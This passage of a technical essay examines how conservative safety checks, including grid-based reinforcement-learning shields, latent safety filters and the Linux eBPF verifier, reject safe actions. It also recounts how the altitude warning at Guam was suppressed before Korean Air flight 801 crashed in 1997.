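The same idea works for the bouncing ball. The grid can use the ball's mechanical energy per kilogram, 9.81p + v²/2, in place of its height p. This energy stays constant between bounces and hits. A grid of 1,300 cells is then enough, and the computation takes 5 seconds. In the original coordinates, a grid coarser than 1,430,000 cells gave a less permissive shield or none at all. The difficulty is finding suitable coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues used knowledge of the system in two of their three case studies, but had to engineer a transformation without it in the third.

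### Finer grids in many dimensions

Suppose the safe set is a box 20 cells wide in each dimension, and the computation removes one layer of cells on every side. This leaves 18 of the 20 cells in each dimension, so the share lost in d dimensions is 1 − 0.9ᵈ. The table compares this loss with the loss on a grid whose cells are half as wide, also with one layer removed on every side.

| Dimensions | Cells, 20 per side | Share lost | Cells, 40 per side | Share lost |
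|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 19% | 1,600 | 10% |
| 6 | 64 million | 47% | 4.1 billion | 26% |
| 10 | about 10¹³ | 65% | about 10¹⁶ | 40% |

If only a thin strip along the boundary is actually dangerous, the grid causes almost all of this loss. In ten dimensions, bringing the loss below 10 per cent would take 191 cells per side, or more than 10²² in total. Performance may fall by a much smaller share, as with the pendulum under VRL.

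Some specifications add dimensions to the state space. A limit on acceleration, or on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), depends on several successive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield for a constraint on the k-th derivative must remember k past states. On a road with 100 positions, a jerk limit (k = 3) can therefore require a table of a million histories. Their algorithm reduces the work by first enforcing the speed limit and discarding every history that breaks it.

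### Overlap in learned representations

A grid is impractical for a robot that steers by camera, because every pixel would add a dimension. Such robots often use a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent, and predicts how an action will change it. A latent safety filter is a shield that uses the latent to decide whether to allow a proposed action. If the compression drops a detail that matters for safety, the filter has to treat a safe situation the same as a dangerous one that differs only in that detail.

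Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many false rejections judging whole cells at once can force in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They use logged transitions, each with a latent, an action and a label of safe or hazard. They group similar latents and similar actions into cells because exact latents almost never repeat. The overlap D₀ is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

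Suppose one cell holds 50 safe transitions and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe transitions and 1 hazard, and a third holds 20 safe transitions and 9 hazards. The 50 safe transitions in the second and third cells share a cell with a hazard. They are half of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.5.

For any filter that gives one decision per cell, the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse without accepting a logged hazard. The proof is short. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, and with it all the safe transitions there. The share it refuses is therefore at least

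D₀ = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

A filter that refuses exactly those cells attains this minimum.

D₀ depends on cell size. If each cell held a single transition, the overlap would be zero, but the filter would only have memorised the log and could not classify new situations. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it does not measure how much any one filter loses by being conservative.

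### Conformal calibration

The filters that Mootz and colleagues actually run use a trained classifier to give a danger score to each pair of latent and action, not each cell. They block an action if its score reaches a threshold. They can therefore separate safe cases from hazardous ones within a cell, unless the cases have the same latent and action.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold so that the filter accepts a hazard with at most a chosen probability δ. Mootz and colleagues chose δ = 0.02 and used 598 hazards held out from training, each from a different episode. They set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, because 0.02 × 599 is 11.98, which rounds down to 11. If a new hazard comes from the same source as these 598, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8 per cent.

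This bound holds for any classifier, however bad. A bad classifier gives safe actions and hazards similar scores, so a threshold that flags 98 per cent of the hazards also flags most safe actions. Calibration therefore controls how many hazards get through, while the latent and the classifier determine how many safe actions the filter refuses.

A calibrated filter is not strictly a conservative approximation, because it lets some hazards through by design. Its guarantee is an average over all hazards, so it may not hold for each type. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated on random actions, so the bound may not hold for the different kinds of actions a planner proposes.

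### Three filters in a maze

In the experiment, a planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The block appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that would follow.

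Mootz and colleagues compared three latents, using the same planner for each. The first was the planner's own latent, trained without safety labels. For the second, they also trained the world model on the labels. The third came from a separate encoder trained on the labels alone. The table also gives results without a filter and for a reference filter that reads the full state, including the block's position, from the simulator. All figures except the overlap are percentages.

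| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 72 | 37 | 11 |
| Planner's latent | 0.96–0.97 | 30 | 39 | 1 | 3 |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.94–0.96 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate safety latent | 0.44–0.46 | 16 | 72 | 6 | 1 |
| Full state | not given | 26 | 74 | 3 | 0 |

A test with 600 pairs of scenes shows why the planner's latent does so badly. The scenes in each pair differ only in the block's position, and the same action is safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. In 484 pairs it rejected the action in both scenes, which is one false rejection per pair, and in the other 116 it accepted the action in both, including the hazardous one. The filter on the separate latent decided both scenes correctly in 86 per cent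 of the pairs. All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of hazards overall, the rate they were calibrated for, but the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15 per cent of the hazards due to the block, compared with 3 per cent for the filter on the separate latent.

The representation matters more as the safety level gets stricter. At δ = 0.2, all three filters reject about 4 per cent of safe actions. At δ = 0.002, the filter on the planner's latent rejects 67 per cent, and the filter on the separate latent rejects 28 per cent.

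Some of the false rejections must come from the classifier rather than the latent. The full state contains everything relevant, yet the filter that reads it rejected more safe actions than the filter that reads the separate latent.

With the separate latent, the ball also touched a wall in 9 of 150 episodes, compared with at most 2 for each of the other filters. This may be because the other filters often brought the ball to a standstill. They stopped the planner in 61 and 68 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22 per cent for the separate latent. These results come from one maze and one world model. A separate encoder also needs many labelled failures, and about one in six of the logged transitions was a hazard. Such failures are easy to produce in a simulator but can damage a real robot.

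### When a small risk is allowed

The shields computed on a grid forbid any action that might lead to harm, however unlikely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the effect with a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushes off course 5 per cent of the time. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly round a building. Shields that allowed a collision risk of 3 or 5 per cent let it fly between the buildings and earn a higher reward.

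If φ permits a small probability of harm, the zero-risk shield is a conservative approximation of φ. Ideally, a shield would enforce the limit on that probability without interfering with any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that already respects it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some systems have no such shield.

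Their proof uses a system that enters one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states, whichever it is, stays within the limit. A shield that never interferes with either of these two policies must permit the fatal action in both states, so it also permits a policy that takes it in both and is certain to cause harm. The shield can't rule out that policy because it has information only about the state the system has entered, not about what the policy would have done in the other one.

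A pessimistic shield is designed as if the policy would take the worst possible action, so it blocks both fatal actions. This is safe but stricter than necessary. A saturated shield permits one of them, such as the one in the first state, and could not allow any more policies without breaking the limit. A saturated shield always exists, but a system usually has many, each permitting different behavior.

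Heck and colleagues know of no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, but they can get close to such a shield. They start from the zero-risk shield and go through the agent's logged decisions, permitting each one if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows would respect the limit. The order matters, because adding a decision of little value early can use up risk that a more useful decision would need.

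In one test, an agent crosses a slippery corridor with a pit. Without a shield, it falls in with a probability of 12.5 per cent, which is within the limit of 20 per cent, so no actions need to be blocked. The zero-risk shield still allowed only 2 per cent of the agent's actions, while the shield built from logs allowed 96.8 per cent. With a limit of 5 per cent, the shield built from logs also allowed only 2 per cent. In a drone task with a limit of 20 per cent, the zero-risk shield allowed 20.7 per cent of actions and the shield built from logs allowed 65.6 per cent. Pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as zero-risk ones in the experiments.

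The extra permissiveness requires data and memory. In most tests, the shields needed about 40,000 construction steps to come close to their final permissiveness. They used up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with at most 11 for the zero-risk shield.

### When no action is permitted

A shield can also run out of permitted actions because the machine's current state is uncertain. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study machines whose movements are known exactly but whose neural network sometimes misreads the sensors. Their shield keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The network's error rates are estimated from limited data and known only as ranges, so many beliefs are consistent with the same readings. The shield encloses these beliefs in an envelope, with a lower and an upper limit for each state's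 probability, and updates the envelope using a convex relaxation. It permits an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every belief in the envelope.

In their worked example there are two states, and the probability of the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. The new limits for the first state are

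(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54 and (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87.

If an action is safe only in the first state and β is 0.6, the shield blocks it, although it may be safe with probability 0.87.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with a simpler shield that keeps a single belief based on the estimated error rates. The table gives the share of 200 runs with each outcome in two tasks, steering an aircraft along a runway (TaxiNet) and avoiding obstacles on a grid (Obstacle). A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. Each shield uses the value of β that gave it the fewest failures.

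| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | Single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle | Envelope | 6% | 80% | 14% |

An older method that tracks which states are possible, but not their probabilities, got stuck in 98 to 99 per cent of the Obstacle runs. On TaxiNet it found no situation from which it could guarantee safety, so it blocked almost every run from the first step. On a pole-balancing task, where each reading nearly identifies the state, every shield that could run completed 97 to 99 per cent of its runs at its best setting, and none got stuck.

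The approximation causes only part of this standstill. In Obstacle, the network reduces 50 states to three possible readings, and even an exact check would have to block many actions under that much uncertainty. The envelope also took too much computation to be practical on the two largest of the four tasks.

If no safe action exists, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirements where possible. On TaxiNet, lowering β from 0.90 to 0.85 reduced the share of the envelope's runs that got stuck from 21.5 to 12 per cent, but failures rose from 25.5 to 43.5 per cent.

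### Adjustable margins

A designer can vary the safety margin with the situation instead of lowering the requirement everywhere. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) tested this on a simulated racing car steered by a neural network. The filter lets the car's clearance from the track's edge shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step, so a small γ makes the car keep a wider margin. A second network estimates how familiar the current sensor readings are, and the filter sets γ between 0.08 for unfamiliar readings and 0.55 for familiar ones.

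With normal grip, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and never crashed with one. Laps took 31.4 seconds on average with γ fixed at 0.08, 30.4 seconds at 0.55 and 30.2 seconds with the adjustable margin. The strictest setting made the car about 4 per cent slower than the adjustable one and prevented no additional crashes.

Borquez and Fisac then lowered the grip without changing the filter's model. The car crashed in 10 of 60 laps at γ = 0.55, but in none at the strict setting of 0.08 or with the adjustable margin. The adjustable margin was also half a second faster than the strict setting. The second network cannot detect a loss of grip, but the method worked because the sharp corners, where grip mattered most, were also unfamiliar to the network. On a slippery but familiar stretch of track, it would keep the margin narrow when the car needed a wide one.

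## The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier

Programmers who add code to a running Linux kernel must work with a fixed checker, the eBPF verifier, whereas people who build shields or train certified networks can usually change both the checker and the system it checks. If the verifier rejects a safe program, the programmer has to rewrite the program until it passes. Linux has had this verifier since 2014, and the public history of eBPF projects shows the problems its false rejections cause. Some critics also argue that its strictness has pushed risky code into places the verifier does not check.

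### Small programs inside the kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, devices and processor time for all other programs, and an error in it can crash the whole machine. eBPF lets users run their own small programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network packets, record what the system is doing or decide which task runs next. Programmers write these programs in C or Rust, and a compiler translates them into bytecode, a list of simple instructions. The verifier examines the bytecode before it loads, and the kernel runs only programs that the verifier accepts.

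According to *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the verifier must establish that an eBPF program uses only the memory the kernel gives it, treats the data there as the right type, releases every lock it takes, eventually finishes, and stays within a small, fixed-size stack. These rules guard against programming errors more than against attackers, since Linux by default lets only privileged users load eBPF programs. No procedure can decide such properties exactly for every program, so the verifier checks a stricter condition.

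### Ranges and bits

An eBPF program has eleven 64-bit registers. The verifier steps through the instructions and records which values each register could hold at that point. For each register it keeps four ranges, much like the interval bounds for neural networks, because a program can treat the bits as a signed or an unsigned number and can use all 64 or only the lower 32. It also marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown.

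A register's range and its known bits can each make the other more precise. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register with the range 2 to 6 and the bits 01x0, where x is unknown. The bits allow only 4 and 6, so the verifier can narrow the range to 4 to 6.

Tests in the program also narrow the verifier's record of possible register values. If a register lies between 5 and 15 and the program tests whether it is greater than 10, the range becomes 11 to 15 on one path and 5 to 10 on the other. The verifier follows both paths unless its record already shows the result, and it accepts the program only if every path it follows is safe. It rejects the program if checking it requires processing more than a million instructions. A three-instruction loop that repeats 350,000 times exceeds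 this limit even if it is safe.

Like interval bounds on a network, this record does not capture how values depend on one another. *Keel* (2026) gives this as the reason the verifier rejects some safe programs.

### Multiplying 1 or 3 by 3

A test program in *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath, 2026) shows how a single arithmetic rule can decide whether a safe program loads:

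1. The program takes a random number, clears every bit except the second-lowest and sets the lowest bit to 1. The result is 1 or 3, which the verifier records as 00x1.
2. It multiplies this number by 3. The result is 3 or 9, in binary 0011 or 1001.
3. It looks at the third bit from the right, which is worth 4. If that bit were 1, the program would return 1, which the rules forbid here. Otherwise it returns 0.

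The third bit is 0 in both 3 and 9, so the program always returns 0 and is safe. To recognise this, the verifier has to multiply 3 by a number with an unknown bit. It uses long multiplication, which adds 0011 (3 times 1) to either 0000 or 0110 (3 times 0 or 2). The old rule wrote the second number as 0xx0. The two unknown bits are always equal, because they come from the same x, but the notation cannot express that, so it also allowed 2 and 4. The possible sums became 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the only pattern that covers them all is xxx1, which stands for every odd number from 1 to 15. This left the third bit unknown, so the verifier followed the forbidden branch and rejected the program. Knowing that the result was between 3 and 9 did not rule out that branch, because the third bit is 1 in both 5 and 7.

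The new rule computes the sum for each value of x separately, then merges the results. Merging 0011 and 1001 gives x0x1, which stands for 1, 3, 9 and 11. Two of these values are still impossible, but the third bit from the right is certainly 0, so the verifier drops the forbidden branch and accepts the program.

Linux has used the new rule since version 6.18. Edamana and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that it is sound for numbers of any length. Across all pairs of 8-bit patterns, it gives the tightest possible result in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for the old rule, but it is less precise than the old rule in 3 per cent. It also takes about 15 per cent longer. With random 64-bit patterns, where products often overflow, it is more precise in only 0.5 per cent of cases. The patterns did not come from real programs, so these figures do not measure how many real programs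 the old rule caused the verifier to reject.

### Seventy-two workarounds

To find out how false rejections affect programmers, Jia and colleagues searched the change logs of popular eBPF projects for keywords and read the results by hand. The projects included Cilium, which connects and protects applications in data centres; Aya, a Rust library for writing eBPF programs; and Katran, which distributes network traffic among servers. The researchers found 72 commits (recorded code changes) that dealt with a verifier problem, and confirmed that the original program had been safe in every case.

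| Workaround | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeds a limit | 27 | BMC became seven programs |
| Steering the compiler towards bytecode that passes | 22 | Cilium loads a pointer with hand-written assembly |
| Rearranging code to help the verifier track a value | 15 | Cilium moved a network-policy check into its own function |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 | Cilium changed a valid memory access that some kernels reject |
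| Rewriting standard functions | 1 | Aya wrote its own routines for filling and copying memory |

The counts add up to 74, probably because they include one case each from two other projects, BMC and Electrode. The nine bugs are faults in the verifier's code, so they are not among the drawbacks of the approximation.

The verifier can reject a correct C program because of how the compiler translated it. This happened in Cilium, where the program read a field that stands for the address of a network packet. The kernel declares that field as a 32-bit number, so the compiler copied it with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier treats the result of such a copy as an ordinary number, and it rejected the program for using a number as an address. The developers had to replace one line of the C code with assembly that the compiler would not change. Many eBPF programs pass the verifier only at one particular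 compiler optimisation setting.

BMC speeds up Memcached, a widely used data store, by answering requests inside the kernel. The task calls for two programs, one for incoming and one for outgoing packets, but the limits on program size forced the developers to split BMC into seven. Each program hands over to the next but cannot pass on its variables directly, so it has to save them in a shared table first. Even the smaller programs exceeded the limit when they looped over the contents of a packet, so the developers had to cap the amount of data that BMC can handle. Linux has since raised the limit.

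*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, compares BMC with a rewrite that does not have to pass the verifier. The original has 513 lines of C, and the rewrite has 326 lines of Rust. On eight processor cores, the original handles 1.92 million requests per second and the rewrite 1.98 million, while Memcached alone handles 365,000. The workarounds therefore slow BMC by at most a few per cent. Their bigger drawbacks were the work they required of programmers and the cap on data size. Some of the difference in length may be due to Rust, but Jia and colleagues point out that the shorter code would fail the verifier if compiled to eBPF.

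The 72 commits cannot show how common false rejections are. A keyword search misses changes whose descriptions do not mention the verifier. It also misses features that developers abandoned after a rejection, because it finds only programs that somebody fixed.

### How many rejections are mistaken

In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 936 reports of verifier rejections from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, rebuilt the programs and tried to load them into a 2025 kernel. The verifier rejected 235, of which 191 (81 per cent) had a bug. The source code was correct in the other 44. The compiler caused 18 of those rejections, a misconfigured environment caused 14 and the verifier itself caused 12.

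If we count the compiler cases, where correct source code compiled to bytecode that the verifier could not verify, 30 of the 235 rejections (13 per cent) come from the kind of mismatch that Jia and colleagues describe. The share among rejections that developers encounter could well be higher, because the kernel's tests include many programs that are meant to fail, and the study excluded every program that the newer kernel accepted, including any that an older verifier had rejected by mistake.

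The study shows that most rejections in this collection were justified, but a programmer often cannot tell whether a particular rejection was. Almost half of the rejections return the same general error code, and the most common message, which reports an invalid memory access, can result from nine different programming errors or from compiler problems. The verifier reports where it stopped, but the cause is usually earlier. Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that searches the verifier's log for the point where the necessary information was lost. On 75 repair tasks, the language model Qwen3.6 27B fixed 22 programs at the first attempt with the ordinary log and 38 with the output of bpfix.

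### Functions that the verifier does not check

Workarounds like these leave the verifier's protection intact, because the altered program still has to pass. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, make the more serious charge that the verifier's limits push functionality into code it does not check. An eBPF program relies on helper functions to read the kernel's data, take a lock or look up a network connection. Helpers are ordinary kernel code, mostly in C, and the verifier checks the arguments that a program passes to a helper but not the helper's own code. According to Jia and colleagues, developers who want a new feature increasingly add a helper for it instead of writing it in eBPF and getting it past the verifier.

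They offer several kinds of evidence:

- Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and developers were adding about 50 every two years.
- Many helpers are complex. Just over half call at least 30 other kernel functions, and about a third call at least 500.
- Of 40 security-related bugs that developers fixed in 2021 and 2022, 18 were in helpers and 22 in the verifier.
- A program that had passed the verifier crashed the kernel through the helper bpf_sys_bpf. The verifier had not looked inside one of the arguments, which contained an invalid address.
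- Another accepted program ran for 800 seconds by nesting calls to the helper bpf_loop, which repeats a piece of code. With more nesting, Jia and colleagues calculate, it could run for millions of years.
- Sixteen helpers, including bpf_loop and two that process text, exist only because eBPF programs cannot easily do the same work themselves.

This evidence shows that helpers are a danger the verifier does not remove. Showing that the verifier's strictness moved risk into helpers would require finding code that the verifier refused (or that nobody tried to write because it would have been refused), a helper that replaced it, and a resulting loss of safety. The paper does not show all three for any helper. The number of helpers could also have grown because people use eBPF for more purposes. Most helpers give access to kernel data and services, and programs would need that access however precise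 the verifier was. For example, bpf_sys_bpf makes an existing system call available. The bug counts are not evidence that risk moved either, because they do not separate the 16 compensating helpers from the rest.

The case for movement is strongest for those 16 helpers, about 6 per cent of the total, and for bpf_loop in particular. The verifier normally has to follow a loop one iteration at a time and soon reaches its instruction limit. The bpf_loop helper makes long loops possible, and an accepted program can use it to hang the kernel. A program that eventually finishes, however long it takes, satisfies a specification that only requires termination. The instruction limit had also kept programs short, and the helper removed that protection, which the specification did not mention.

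Jia and colleagues show that risk could have moved into helpers in general, and they make a plausible case that it did for a few of them. Reading the discussions in which kernel developers proposed each helper could settle how many were added because of the verifier.

### Making the verifier more precise

If the verifier is too strict, one remedy is to keep it but make it reject fewer safe programs, as the new multiplication rule does. Vishwanathan and colleagues address a fault that had affected Linux for more than three years. Suppose the verifier has recorded a register's range as 0 to 15, but the bits it has recorded show that the value is exactly 15. The program then checks whether the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier looked only at the range, so it followed the path for values of at most 10 and set the range to 0 to 10. The program can never take that path, because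 the value is 15. But the verifier had no way to record that a register has no possible value, so when it detected the contradiction, it reset the register to "any value" and continued.

The verifier could then reject a safe program because of instructions that never run, or use up its million-instruction limit checking them. In one incident, it rejected valid Cilium programs after a machine restarted, which cut off an entire cluster of computers from the network. The cluster was already in use, and no programmer was at hand to find a workaround.

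The new check tests whether any number fits all the ranges and the bits at once, and drops the path if none does. Vishwanathan and colleagues proved that it detects every such contradiction and never reports a false one. In one test, a program had a loop of 350,000 iterations on a path that could never run. The old verifier hit its limit, while the new one accepted the program after 10 instructions. Across 5,563 program configurations from Cilium and the kernel's tests, the check lengthened verification by 1.48 per cent on average. No verdict changed, as expected, because all the valid programs in these collections already passed the old verifier. Linux has adopted the central step of the method.

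Two other projects, BCF and PCB, leave the hard cases to software outside the kernel. If the verifier cannot establish a property, that software supplies a proof, and a checker inside the kernel only has to confirm that it is valid. *Keel* reports that this approach has let through thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject. It also reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the kernel's proof checker, some of which could let unsafe programs through. Keel itself is a replacement for BCF's checker, written and proved correct in the proof language Lean.

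A more precise verifier takes a little more time and requires more code that has to be correct. False rejections are a nuisance, but a bug in this code can make the verifier unsound. Computer-checked proofs reduce that danger, but they require considerable expert work for each new rule. Programmers also still have to satisfy a checker that works on bytecode they did not write, which is Jia and colleagues' main objection to this line of work.

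### Replacing the verifier with Rust

Rex, a system that Jia and colleagues presented in 2025, does not use the verifier. Programmers write their kernel programs in safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rules out most memory errors. A trusted library connects these programs to the kernel's helper functions and ensures that arguments have the right types. Rex uses runtime checks for properties that are hard to establish beforehand. It checks that array indices are in bounds, monitors stack use where necessary, and uses a timer to stop programs that run too long. When a check fails, Rex ends the program, releases its locks, and removes it from the kernel, along with any other Rex programs that share its data.

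Rex replaces the verifier with a compiler and runtime checks. It needs no limit on program size, so developers don't have to split BMC into pieces. Rex also leaves out bpf_loop and the two text-processing helpers, because Rust programs can loop and process text without them. This supports the narrower version of the 2023 argument, that a few helpers exist only because of the verifier.

Rex's main drawback is that it catches some errors only after the program has loaded. The verifier would reject a program that might read past the end of an array, whereas Rex may load it and then stop it partway through. The kernel keeps running, but whatever depended on the program stops. Rex's timer also cannot interrupt programs that run inside a hardware interrupt.

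Rex also relies on more code being correct. The Rust compiler is larger than the eBPF verifier, and Rex's library contains 360 lines of unsafe Rust that the compiler cannot fully check. Rex adds little running time in most tests, though the time to take and release a lock rises from 130 to 183 nanoseconds. Developers must write their programs in Rust and rebuild them for each kernel version.

Rex still rejects some safe programs, because Rust's rules are also a conservative approximation. Rust programmers normally get around these rules by marking code as unsafe, which Rex forbids. The advantage is that programmers already know the rules, and the error messages refer to their own source code.

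A 2026 redesign of Rex moves back towards proving programs safe before they run. In *Slaying the BPF Verifier* (Gattani, 2026), a talk for the Linux Plumbers Conference, Aniket Gattani of Google says the first version's runtime protection caused considerable architectural and performance trade-offs. The measurements by Jia and colleagues suggest milder ones. The new Rex checks programs at compile time, using Rust's type system and an additional compiler pass, so that none can fail in a way that needs an emergency stop.

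This recovers much of the certainty that the first version gave up, but it probably also brings back false rejections. A compiler that guarantees no failures must reject any program whose array accesses it cannot prove valid, even if they all are. In 2025, Jia and colleagues had warned that automatic checks of this kind would probably recreate the old mismatch between programmers and verifier if they rely on exploring a program's paths. Gattani combines the new Rex with the ghOSt scheduler as a proof of concept and wants to discuss adding Rex to Linux. A working scheduler is good evidence that complex programs can pass the new checks, but how many safe programs the checks reject is still unknown.

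## Safeguards switched off before two fatal accidents: Guam 1997 and Tempe 2018

Unlike the eBPF verifier, many safeguards can be switched off, and people may do this when false alarms become a burden, as some users of AI coding agents do with permission prompts. Before an airliner crashed at Guam in 1997, US officials had suppressed a warning system there because of nuisance alerts, the aviation term for warnings about situations that need no action. Fear of false alarms also led Uber to delay emergency braking in a test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

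### The altitude warning system at Guam

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into Nimitz Hill on 6 August 1997 while approaching Guam's airport at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The equipment that guides aircraft down at the right angle was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, and they went below the minimum altitude too early. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the captain had not properly briefed and flown the approach and that the other two crew members had not checked him effectively. It listed the suppression of the airport's minimum safe altitude warning system (MSAW) as a contributing factor.

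MSAW belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. It follows aircraft on radar and alerts the controller when one is too low or soon will be, and the controller then warns the crew. The FAA's *Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW)* (1976) describes two checks:

- The terrain check divides the area into squares 2 miles on a side and stores the height of the highest known obstacle in each. It raises an alert if an aircraft is less than 500 feet above that height. It also projects the aircraft's path 30 seconds ahead, with a smaller margin of 300 feet, and tests whether a climb from there would clear the terrain.
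- The approach check applies to aircraft that are about to land. It raises an alert if one is 100 feet below the lowest altitude that the procedure allows at that stage, or if it will be 200 feet below within 15 seconds.

Guam had a later version of the system. According to the FAA's *Standards and Guidelines to Define and Adapt Values* (1998), this version also uses squares 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) on a side and rounds each height up to the next 100 feet.

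The terrain grid is a conservative approximation, like the grids used to compute shields, because the worst point in a square determines how the whole square is treated. Suppose the exact rule is that an aircraft must stay 500 feet above the ground directly below it. Flight 801 hit the hill about 660 feet above sea level. In a square whose highest point is at that height, the system rounds 660 up to 700, adds 500 and raises an alert for any aircraft below 1,200 feet. The controller therefore gets an alert for an aircraft at 1,100 feet over the sea in the same square, even though it has more than twice the required clearance.

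The 30-second projection assumes that the aircraft will continue on its present course, so it can raise an alert about a hill that the pilot is about to turn away from. It can also raise an alert too late if an aircraft suddenly turns towards an obstacle, as the FAA warned in 1976. MSAW as a whole is therefore not sound, even though its grid is conservative.

### Where the nuisance alerts came from

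The NTSB established that the FAA suppressed the alerts at Guam because there were too many nuisance alerts, but it did not link the nuisance alerts to the terrain grid. When the NTSB asked for documents giving the reasons for the change, the FAA could not explain those reasons, according to the accident report.

The indirect evidence is mixed. After the accident, the FAA helped two other airports with large numbers of alerts, Aspen in Colorado and Palm Springs in California. Both lie next to high mountains, where a coarse grid raises the limit most. But many of the nuisance alerts that remained at Guam came from aircraft turning towards the runway on visual approaches. According to the FAA's 1998 standards, such a turn can cause trouble because the computer projects the aircraft straight ahead, past the approach corridor it is about to join. That problem comes from the prediction and would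 remain even with a perfect terrain map.

Guam is thus a documented case of people bypassing a safeguard because of nuisance alerts, though a conservative approximation is only a possible cause of the bypass.

### A temporary change that lasted thirty months

When the FAA installed MSAW at Guam in 1990, the system covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In March 1993, staff prepared new settings that suppressed all alerts within 54 nautical miles. This left a ring one nautical mile wide, far from the airport, with 3.6 per cent of the original area. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) says that the Guam facility, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed on this as a stopgap, but nobody documented the agreement.

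The new settings took effect in February 1995, and the FAA then missed several chances to reverse them:

- In July 1995, FAA inspectors noted that the alerts were off. The FAA had no policy on MSAW at the time, so they recorded this for information only and nobody had to act on it. Their report mentions a notice to pilots, but investigators could not find one.
- In April 1996, the facility received new software with the same ring.
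- In April 1997, a second inspection report did not mention the suppression at all.

In August 1997, the controller who handled flight 801 did not know that the system was practically useless. Bypasses in general carry this danger because, unlike workarounds, they remove the protection, and people not involved in the decision may keep relying on it.

### The warning that flight 801 did not get

After the crash, the NTSB and the FAA ran the flight's radar track through the Guam software without the 54-mile suppression. The NTSB's *Airplane Performance Study* (1998) reports that the simulated system raised an alert 64 seconds before impact, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet. The minimum altitude on that part of the approach was 2,000 feet.

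The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) records the Board's conclusion that an MSAW warning would have left time for the radar controller to tell the control tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill. This is plausible but not certain, because the radar controller had turned to other duties after handing the flight over to the tower. However, MSAW would have sounded an alarm as well as displaying a message.

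The simulated alert came from the approach check, not the terrain grid. The FAA's 54-mile suppression turned off both checks, although the software could suppress terrain alerts in a chosen area and leave the approach check on. If the terrain check caused most of the nuisance alerts, the FAA could have silenced it near the airport and still have warned flight 801. If the approach check caused most of them, the FAA could have adjusted that check's limits.

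Two other safeguards were working that night, but neither gave a useful warning. A separate radar system for aircraft en route also had an altitude warning, with a single minimum altitude for the whole approach area. It displayed a silent alert about six seconds before the crash, which the controller did not notice. The aircraft's ground proximity warning system called out heights and, nine seconds before impact, the excessive rate of descent. It gave no "terrain" or "pull up" warning. Every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, so to limit nuisance alerts the designers had made those warnings much less sensitive when the wheels and flaps are set for landing.

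A newer version of the on-board system does better because it compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. In a simulation of flight 801, it gave a caution about 60 seconds before impact and a pull-up warning about 45 seconds before.

### Tuning the system instead of silencing it

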